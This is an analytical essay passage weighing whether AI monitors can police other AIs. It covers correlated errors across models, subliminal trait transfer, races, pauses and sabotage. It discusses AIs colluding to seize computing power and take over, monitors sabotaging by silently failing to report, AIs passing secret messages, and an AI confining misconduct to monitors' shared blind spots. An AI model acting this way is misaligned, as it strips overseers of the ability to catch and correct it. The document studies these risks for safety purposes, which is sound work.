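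The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the safety case depends on whether both are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require a predictor to make many underestimates of danger that fit together, and few predictors would do so by chance. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training favours those few predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but they rest on assumptions about training that LawZero has yet to test, and the paper doesn't give a finished method for labelling the data.

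The result also excludes several dangers that matter for a monitor: honest mistakes, misuse by the monitor's owner, several predictors working together, and inputs designed to fool the predictor. A misaligned AI would produce such inputs if it looked for actions that its guardrail would misjudge. Even one honest mistake could be enough to cause a disaster if the action were an order for materials to make a pathogen.

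A police AI may also need to be as capable as the AI it watches. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) contains theorems showing that a filter weaker than the AI it protects can't reliably block every harmful prompt, and the 2025 proposal for Scientist AI accepts that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the AI it oversees. Critics ask why anyone with such a guardrail would use the untrusted AI at all. This is a good question for a developer choosing its own AI, though the developer might answer that customers want an agent that acts and not only a predictor. The question has less force when the police watch other people's AIs, because the police don't choose what those people build.

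Scientist AI may also come late. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero launched with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These would first act as guardrails for models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. $40 million is a small budget for matching the ability of the models Scientist AI is meant to watch. Amodei, meanwhile, fears a dangerous swarm within six to twelve months.

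If it works, Scientist AI will repair the premise about trust more thoroughly than Drexler's design, because it removes the flaw that the monitor might share with the AI it watches. LawZero also claims, in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. But somebody would still have to install the guardrail and obey it when it blocks a profitable action. Bengio told Fortune in January 2026 that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible", and that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands". He doesn't think a technical solution is enough, so LawZero also has a board that helps it decide how others may use its work.

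### More computing power for the defence

The requirement that a monitor match the AI it watches is easier to meet if many weaker monitors can do the work of one strong one. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, argues in *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance* that they could, which would give defenders an advantage. He still rejects the slogan that good people with AI will always beat bad people with AI. Better vaccine design, for instance, doesn't help if nobody can distribute the vaccine before an outbreak spreads.

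Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just finished a new AI has enough computers to run an enormous number of copies of older ones. In Brundage's phrase, "old AIs can gang up on new AIs". The developer can have an older AI examine the same behaviour thousands or millions of times, or reason about it at great length. It can also train some of the older AIs to specialise in spotting deception or defending computers, which might let them beat a newer AI that is better overall but less expert in those areas.

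Suppose the older AI costs a tenth as much to run as the new one. If the developer spends as much on checking as on running the new AI, the older one can read everything ten times. If each reading has a 20% chance of catching a piece of misconduct, independently of the others, ten readings will catch it 89% of the time. But if the older AI can't recognise half of all misconduct however often it reads, no amount of computing power will raise the share caught above 50%. Extra readings can catch what was missed through carelessness or bad luck, but they don't help with a shared blind spot, a class of cases that every monitor in a group misses.

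Brundage also acknowledges that easy copying can help an unsafe AI, since the computers that trained it can immediately run many copies of it. The defence has the advantage only while it controls those computers. His argument is therefore strongest when a developer checks its own new AI before release, and much weaker when a careless rival has trained the AI or thieves have copied it.

His main condition is that a sizable share of the world's computing power must actually go to checking, instead of to homework, advertisements and pictures for blog posts. He doesn't know how to ensure this and asks for more research on it. So his argument supports the premise that the police will be capable enough only if the premise about deployment is also true. It gives no further reason to trust the police, because older models from the same developer may have the same faults as the new one.

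### The period when AIs can help without being able to take over

In his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats policing as one part of a larger programme and asks when it could work. He describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AIs speed up the research that produces still more capable AIs. In the other, people use AIs they can control safely to make the next ones safer. He wants people to keep the safety loop ahead of the capability loop, or else slow the capability loop down.

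The AIs would do three kinds of work. They would help people make each new level of AI capability safe, which includes watching for misaligned AIs at large and securing the world's computers against them. They would measure and forecast the risk of developing more capable AI. They would also help people hold back when that risk is too high, by negotiating agreements between rivals, inspecting projects without exposing trade secrets, or even shutting down dangerous projects through cyberattacks. Enforcement could ultimately involve armies that use AI, which Carlsmith calls one of the scariest applications of his idea.

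In a follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he explains that he thinks the effort is necessary because humans will probably run out of time if AIs do the work of making AI more capable while safety still depends on "slow, scarce humans". The reply uses the same premise about human slowness, but applies it to catching criminals instead of to research.

The best time for this work is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but unable to take over, given the precautions against them. People would have to reach that stage, stay there as long as possible, get the AIs to do useful safety work, and put enough resources into that work. Better precautions would lengthen this stage, because they would let people safely use more capable AIs.

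*AI for AI safety* also lists ways this could fail. There may be no sweet spot, because AIs able to help that much may already be able to take over. Developers may pass through it too quickly to benefit. They may also be unable to get good safety work out of the AIs, either because people can't evaluate the results or because the AIs deliberately do the work badly. Sabotage would be especially hard to notice in an AI monitor, because when it doesn't report a problem, there appears to be no problem.

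On Carlsmith's account, then, the premise that suitable AIs will be available may hold only for a limited time. There may be a stage when AIs are capable enough to police others but still weak enough for people to control, and a race shortens it. To stay in that stage, developers must be able to hold back, but according to the reply's first premise, they can't. Carlsmith expects people to be sceptical of anyone who races to the brink and promises to stop at the last second, and he worries that developers will treat the idea of using AI for safety as an excuse to push ahead. He has since joined Anthropic, and in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* he considers, speaking only for himself, how people could hold back.

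## The case against relying on AI police

Critics make three independent arguments against relying on AI police. The policing AIs may have the same defect as the AIs they watch. The policing AIs may gain more by cooperating with other AIs than by serving people. And the race may produce dangerous AIs before anyone has AI police that can handle them.

### The police may share the defect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discuss AI policing in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if people can't get one AI to do good work for them, "adding more AIs is unlikely to help". A monitor is also an AI, and its developers train it with the same methods that failed to make the watched AI trustworthy. Yudkowsky and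 Soares think that schemes in which AIs watch each other look safer only because their complexity makes it hard to see where they would fail.

How much this matters depends on how bad the methods are. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts human extinction if researchers build superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity) with anything like current methods, because such an AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals. If so, a second superintelligence trained the same way would very likely have wrong goals too, and nobody could rely on it as a monitor, even if its goals differed from the first one's.

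If the methods fail only some of the time, extra monitors could help a lot. Suppose each monitor has a 30% chance of being untrustworthy, and one honest monitor is enough to raise the alarm. If the monitors fail independently, the chance that three of them are all untrustworthy is less than 3%. But if there is a 20% chance that the training method everyone uses has made every monitor untrustworthy, the chance that all of them are untrustworthy stays above 20% however many the developer adds.

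So the argument fails if most of the danger comes from accidents specific to each AI, or if a monitor can do its job without good aims. A spam filter works without good aims because it only sorts messages, and a monitor that only sorted an agent's actions into ordinary and suspicious ones might be just as harmless. But Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people can build monitors clever enough to see through every trick but not clever enough to betray their owners. The argument would not apply to Bengio's Scientist AI, if it worked, because LawZero wants to train it by a different method.

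Yudkowsky and Soares also ask what people would do after catching an AI cheating. If an alarm went off, developers who don't know how to make an AI trustworthy would know something was wrong but not how to fix it. They could retrain the AI until the alarm stopped, but that might only teach it to avoid triggering the alarm. Otherwise they would have to stop using the AI, which would set back a company in a race.

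### The police may change sides

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, which suits the children. The children keep a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot, but this works only until the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest. Brin's scheme, in which AIs earn computing power by reporting each other, could fail in the same way, because AIs far more capable than people might be able to seize the supply of computers.

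They expect misaligned AIs to be most tempted to work together when people use AIs to solve the alignment problem. If that work succeeded, people would have a superintelligence that served them, and the misaligned AIs that had helped build it would never get another chance at power. Those AIs would therefore look especially hard for a way to work together just before the work was finished.

AIs could collude without having a defect in common. Two AIs from rival companies might want quite different things, yet each might prefer sharing control of the world to being switched off. A bank that buys its agents from one company and its monitor from a competitor has protected itself against a shared defect, but not necessarily against collusion.

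In a 2022 online discussion with Drexler, Yudkowsky argued that if 20 entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, it is hubris to imagine that people can make them choose betrayal. Whether an AI does better by betraying the others depends on what it expects them to do. Suppose an informer receives a reward worth 1, and a successful takeover gives each of the 20 AIs a share worth 50,000. The takeover succeeds only if nobody informs, and if it fails the plotters get nothing. An AI that thinks each of the other 19 is 50% likely to stay silent puts the chance of success at about 1 in 500,000, so it does better to inform. If it thinks each is 95% likely to stay silent, the chance of success is 38%, and it does far better to join. The two choices are equally good when it thinks each is about 57% likely to stay silent.

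Drexler's conditions for making collusion difficult would mostly lower an AI's confidence that the others will stay silent. Yudkowsky expects very capable AIs to restore that confidence by predicting one another. Each would work out how the others probably think, then cooperate with those it expected to cooperate in return. People couldn't join such a pact because they can't predict AIs well enough. If they could, he added, they could negotiate with a single AI and wouldn't need AIs to watch each other.

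Drexler replied that dismissing promising approaches requires "something like a theorem", and that generalities about smart entities are not enough. He also objected to picturing AIs as minds with plans of their own, arguing that a system can do a task at a superintelligent level without wanting anything. He pointed to language models, which developers had trained to predict text. Yudkowsky agreed that there would be no proof and that some possible group of 20 superintelligences would contain a traitor. He thought it mattered more which kinds of AI would actually come out of developers' training methods before it was too late.

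Drexler is right that Yudkowsky had no proof that AI police would collude. But Drexler's example has weakened since 2022, because developers now also reward language models for completing tasks, and Bengio blames that training for much of their misbehaviour. The lack of a proof is also not a good enough reason to rely on AI police for human survival.

The two came closer to agreeing about less capable AIs. Yudkowsky accepted that people might keep relatively weak AIs from cooperating, but asked how those AIs could stop the stronger ones that somebody else would build six months later. Drexler answered that weak AIs can still be excellent at limited tasks, such as designing equipment, planning, and attacking their own side's defences to find the gaps. Defenders could build up enormous physical resources before any stronger AI existed, which would limit the effect of whatever it planned. This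 answer requires somebody to pay for the defences early and keep them away from people who would misuse them, and racing companies have little reason to do either.

Yudkowsky also objects that policing gives AIs practice at thinking about minds and deception. He would rather build a single AI that thought only about one technology, with an alarm that went off if it began to think about minds. That alarm wouldn't work for AIs whose job is to spot each other's deceptions, because the job requires them to think about minds.

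The collusion argument fails if the AIs have no aims beyond the task at hand, if they are too weak to take over, or if modest rewards satisfy them. If the share of a takeover in the example were worth only ten times the informer's reward, an AI would join only if it thought each of the others was at least 89% likely to stay silent. The supplement observes that AIs can already send each other secret messages, even when developers trained them separately, but this shows only that they have a means of colluding, not a motive. Tests can't easily settle the matter, because AIs that would collude only when they expected to win would behave well until then, which Karnofsky calls the King Lear problem.

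### The race may outrun the police

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for limits on AI, calls the contest to build AI that nobody can control a "suicide race". The winner would be the first to lose control, and everyone else would lose too, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race gains power over its rivals. In 2024 Tegmark argued against a plan, which Amodei then favoured, for a coalition of democracies to reach powerful AI first. He said he had yet to hear an argument about Chinese competition that made sense if the race was a suicide race. He argued that even someone who fears permanent dictatorship much more than extinction should agree, because an AI that nobody controls is no use to a dictator.

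The argument is simplest if the winner is certain to lose control of its AI. Suppose instead that the winner might keep control, and that the two countries involved are equally strong. Each country values building a controlled AI first at 100, a rival's controlled AI at 20, an uncontrolled AI at 0, and both countries holding back at 50. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

| Chance that the winner keeps control | Better for both countries | Would a country race if its rival held back? |
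|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Both hold back | No |
| 50% to 83% | Both hold back | Yes |
| Above 83% | Both race | Yes |

In all three rows, a country that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too, unless the chance of control is zero. So Tegmark's conclusion that racing is pointless even against a determined rival requires control to be close to impossible. At lower odds of disaster, the countries still do better if both hold back, but each needs some assurance that the other will.

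Moderately good AI police could make that assurance harder to get. If they raised the chance of control from 40% to 70%, both countries would still be better off if neither raced. But each would gain by cheating on an agreement not to race, so inspection alone would no longer be enough and somebody would have to enforce the agreement.

Supporters of AI policing can reply that Tegmark assumes what he needs to prove, since people would be able to control the AI if the police worked. That would be a fair reply if the race didn't affect the quality of the police, but it probably does. People need time to build monitors, test them and learn from their mistakes, and the race reduces that time. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. He fears that this process, called recursive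 self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. People might then use monitors built for one generation on the next before testing them on it. The police would need an even longer head start if attackers have the advantage over defenders, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes believes.

Joining the race in order to build AI police can also speed it up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. Amodei says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi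 Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company that races towards superintelligence to set an example induces others to race too. If the best company's precautions are inadequate, getting everyone to copy them does little to make up for the lost time.

This argument would fail if control turned out to be easy, or if the AI police improved as fast as the AIs they watched. It would also be much weaker if the leader could slow down for a year without being overtaken, because the leader could spend that year working on the police.

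### Halting, pacing and sabotage

Many critics want to stop the race. MIRI believes that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert catastrophe. Tegmark wants governments to regulate AI as they do aircraft and medicines. A company could release a system only after demonstrating that people could control it, with a numerical limit on the risk that they could not. The rule would allow useful AI tools that met this standard, but for now it would ban AIs much more capable than people, because nobody can yet give such a guarantee for them.

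The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have a more detailed plan. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so China would probably have to take part. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

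A company could also pause first, on its own. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that ends if others don't follow. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams and move its researchers to alignment and products, so it would keep them and could stay in the market. Such a pause limits what the company can lose by going first. But the company must judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are really following, and Irving says companies tend not to act on such evidence.

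Amodei wants to slow down without stopping. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't deceive or attack anyone competently, and using them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he thinks researchers could now use extra time well. In November 2026 he proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement and a managed pace for the most advanced AI. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He also expects well-directed AIs to be among the best defences against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously, so he accepts part of the argument for AI police, even though people often quote him against it.

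Amodei's critics think he asks for too little. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. He had compared Amodei's original plan to driving at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90 through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. The comparison is persuasive if nobody can tell how close the danger is, but if evaluators can see it coming, slowing down gives developers more time to stop.

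The evaluators may also lack the power to make anyone slow down. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. This objection applies to voluntary evaluators and would apply much less to the laws Amodei has since proposed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the belief that voluntary pauses can't end the race between states. Eric Schmidt, who said that AI systems should police AI, wrote it with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. But under their scheme, human governments do the policing by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects.

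Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. The rival may lose control of the AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. They therefore expect a threatened state to interfere, perhaps first by secretly degrading the rival's training runs and ultimately by bombing its data centres. If every state expects this, none will dare to try building superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the leading powers. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and be sufficiently open with other states about what happens inside them.

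The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on timing. A country can retaliate from its submarines after a nuclear attack, and its enemy knows this. Sabotage has to come before a rival's project succeeds, because a rival with a superintelligence might be able to block the sabotage. If a state has an 80% chance of noticing a project in time and an 80% chance of then disabling it, the project survives 36% of the time, and a government that expects to gain lasting dominance might accept those odds. A state might also start a war by mistaking an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the cyberattacks comparatively simple to prepare, but they list watching rival projects and deciding what should trigger a response among the hard problems. The scheme would also do little against an AI that had already escaped.

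### Whether the alternatives need AI police too

Defenders of AI policing answer that all these plans require monitoring. Somebody must check that a country has stopped training advanced models, that a company is keeping to a limit on the pace of AI development, or that a rival's data centre isn't running a forbidden project. The records would be too long for people to read in full, so AIs would probably do much of the reading. If those AIs were untrustworthy, no one could rely on the treaty.

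Critics have a good response in the case of a halt. Inspectors could learn a great deal by counting chips and measuring data centres' electricity use, and simple software can help with both. For tasks that did require AI, a halt would keep the watched systems from becoming much more capable than the monitors, and inspectors could keep using models that people had studied for years. The response is weaker for Amodei's plan, in which AIs continue to improve, and for sabotage, in which governments must discover what their rivals are trying to hide.

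Defenders also say that the agreements may never come. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees of leading AI companies, concedes that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. China's first response to Amodei's September essay, which also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China, was hostile. The Chinese commerce ministry condemned the essay, Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

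Some signs point the other way. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei within days, and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down. Amodei's November essay mentions that the White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than a treaty, but the two governments would need a channel like it to negotiate or enforce one.

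That an agreement is hard to reach is a reason to prepare for failure, as Lifland does with his fallback, but it isn't evidence that AI police would work. If a treaty and trustworthy AI police are both unlikely, a government has reason to work on both, and to be wary of anyone who uses the prospect of AI police to argue for giving up on the treaty.

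## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A bank that buys its AI agents from one company and its monitor from a rival is protected against shared defects only if the two companies' models make different mistakes. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from tests with known answers, where researchers can count how often models get the same questions wrong.

### Why more monitors may not help

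Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of bad acts. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same act one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). A fourth such monitor would cut that to one in ten thousand.

Now suppose that 5% of bad acts fall in a shared blind spot. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, so someone who tested the monitors one at a time would notice no difference. They miss everything in the blind spot and about 5.3% of the rest. The share of bad acts that all of *m* monitors miss is then

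0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053^*m*

For three monitors this comes to about 5%, fifty times the figure for independent monitors. It is still about 5% for a hundred monitors, because adding monitors shrinks only the second term. This kind of failure can happen without any intent to collude if the monitors share a weakness.

A blind spot of this size is tolerable if the watched AI doesn't know where it is. The chance that two bad acts chosen at random both escape is 0.25%, so the monitors would soon catch a careless AI. But an AI that has found the blind spot, perhaps by noticing which of its small offences bring no response, can limit its bad acts to that blind spot. The monitors would then catch none of them, despite a 90% score in testing.

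### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers once had a similar hope for ordinary programs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

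Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

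Each program succeeded on more than 99% of the cases, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

The students made the same mistakes without copying each other. For example, a program can tell whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two angles. The joint failures occurred across both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several of its faults with others. Some parts of a problem will mislead many people who approach it in the usual way.

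Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of misdescribing it. In their original conclusion, Knight and Leveson had accepted that extra versions might still help and that one small program might not be typical. They objected to calculating the benefit by multiplying failure rates.

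*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with AI models in place of the students. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems. In about two-thirds of pairs, the two programs failed the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance, and the overlap was greater on unusual inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed. Letting five programs vote raised the chance of a fully correct result from 88% to 91%, only 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all five, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference.

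### The same wrong answers

Test questions allow comparisons between many more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against a third by chance. On another set, answered by 349 models and consisting mostly of ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. The overlap can be greater in specialised subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an overlap of 87% on a test of Colombian law.

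Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others. A grader marked a wrong answer correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Similarly, a monitor could approve an agent's faulty reasoning because it would have reasoned the same way.

Simply counting agreements would make good models look alike, because they often agree by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of similarity:

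κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on about 65% of the questions, nearly always because both were right. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.4. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

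Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Meta model. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Meta model 51%. Forbidding a model to judge itself is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

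The most worrying result for AI policing is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this when they sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. If this continues as AI improves, monitors will increasingly fail on the same cases.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for programming, where the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The tasks may explain the difference, since a program can go wrong in many ways, while a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, one of which is often tempting. The models in the two 2025 studies are much weaker than today's, so it's unclear which pattern holds for the models that companies would now use to police other AIs.

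Even if mistakes do become more alike, joint mistakes could become rarer, because each model makes fewer of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If two monitors each miss a share *p* of bad acts, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose that *p* falls from 30% to 10% while ρ doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The share that both monitors miss falls from about 15% to 6%, but the second monitor now catches only 36% of what the first one misses, down from 49%. Progress in AI could therefore improve monitoring while making a second monitor less valuable.

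### When every model is wrong

An AI police force may need only one model to raise the alarm, so mistakes shared by a whole group of models matter more than mistakes shared by two. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority's label as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

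Kohli also calculated how many independent votes the group was worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding any number of similar judges would raise that to no more than about 2.6. On the same measure, groups of human raters were equivalent to between four and six votes. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, and a model that disagrees with most people isn't always mistaken. But differences in difficulty, measured by how much the human raters disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall.

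In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) looked for questions that every model on the market gets wrong. The study covered up to 67 models from 21 providers, including several leading models from mid-2026.

| Task | Questions | Questions on which every model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Harder competition mathematics | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
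| Competitive programming (18 models) | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (52 models) | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, written answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

The rate in the first row happens to be close to the 5% blind spot in the three-monitor example, but with so few failures the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the failures might also be errors in the answer key, which would make every good model look wrong on the same questions.

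The two science rows include the same 79 questions, and in multiple-choice form at least one model answered each of them correctly. Chen attributes the difference between the rows to the format, since a few models in a large group will pick the right option by luck. Monitors that answer only "suspicious" or "not suspicious" may look equally good in a test for the same reason. But an alarm raised by luck isn't much use, because the same monitor will also raise alarms about harmless acts by chance.

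Chen also proves that comparing monitors two at a time isn't enough to work out how often a whole group will fail together. Suppose that three monitors each miss 10% of bad acts, and that each pair has 1% of bad acts that both miss. The share that all three miss could be zero, if each pair's joint misses are different acts, or 1%, if they are the same acts. In the first mathematics test, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairs predicted that all the AI models would fail together on about 2% of the questions, less than half the true figure. A company that buys several monitors should therefore test them as a group.

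### Traits that pass from one model to another

The mistakes discussed so far are errors of knowledge and reasoning, but critics of AI police mostly fear that the models will share aims. Experiments on subliminal learning are more relevant to that fear. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up.

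In experiments published in 2025, researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. They threw away any reply that contained something other than numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student started as a copy of the teacher's base model, the general model that developers adapt for particular uses. After training, the student often named the owl as its favourite animal, though the lists never mentioned owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small Qwen model.

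Cloud and colleagues concluded that the trait passes through numbers only when teacher and student share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that this isn't strictly true, in experiments on small research models that varied what teacher and student had in common. When both started as the same model, 97% of the students came to favour the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did, and the typical increase in the probability of naming it was 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different random weights and read their training data in different orders, only 19% did, and the typical increase was less than one percentage point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because the signal in the numbers depends partly on internal patterns peculiar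 to each model.

The effect also depends on how developers train the student. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. Students named the cat as their favourite 3% of the time when the researchers adjusted all their weights, but 87% of the time when they trained only a small add-on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the whole effect to this kind of add-on. Feng and colleagues disagree, because they also produced the effect in other ways, such as by supplying many more lists.

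A company that uses its agents to write training data for its own monitor could pass on a defect in this way, and no one would be able to see it in the data. Using a monitor with a different base model would greatly reduce that risk. These experiments show how models could come to share a defect, but a fondness for cats is much simpler than an intention to deceive, so we can't tell from them how likely a dangerous defect is to spread this way.

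Ordinary text may pass traits to a wider range of models than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe related experiments in which a teacher with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom, answered everyday questions. The experimenters used an AI judge to remove answers that hinted at the preference, but the preference still passed to students, including some from other model families. Later work found subtle traces in the remaining answers that the first judge had missed but that people and AI judges could often identify.

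### Why rivals build similar models

Models make many of the same mistakes even when they come from different companies, so switching suppliers leaves most of the overlap in place. In the larger data set of Kim and colleagues, sharing a developer raised the agreement between two models' wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an underlying design raised it by about 8. When models shared neither, their wrong answers still agreed about 40% of the time, roughly three times the rate for random guesses.

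*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists several reasons why different models can make the same mistakes. Companies train their models on overlapping collections of public text and measure progress with the same tests. Some build on the same base models or train on the output of another company's model. Feng and colleagues add that models now filter training text, label which answers are better and judge finished work, so one model's errors can reach many others. A race probably encourages all this, since learning from a rival's model is quicker than starting from scratch.

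Training methods also seem to affect how similar models' mistakes are. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary results suggest that an unusual internal design may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different from those of other models.

Yet the 27 student programs had no common supplier, and they failed together because parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Different monitors will probably miss some of the same misconduct too, because some of it will be hard for any observer to recognise. Monitors can also share an error introduced by their owners. If a bank gives five monitors the same written definition of a forbidden transfer, all five may overlook whatever the definition leaves out. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes this point about software, where different models can correct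 each other's errors but not an error in the specification they all follow.

### Choosing monitors that differ

Deliberately choosing different models helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the outputs of 38 models to estimate how differently they produce text. Groups chosen to be diverse on this measure settled on the same wrong answer less often than other equally capable groups, and their votes were more often correct.

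The benefit of combining different models can disappear if some of them are less accurate. When Chen combined three models of similar quality, they scored about 3 percentage points higher than three answers from the best single model. But when models of unequal quality voted on a hard test, the group scored on average 10 points lower than its best member, because the weaker models outvoted the strong one. On the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

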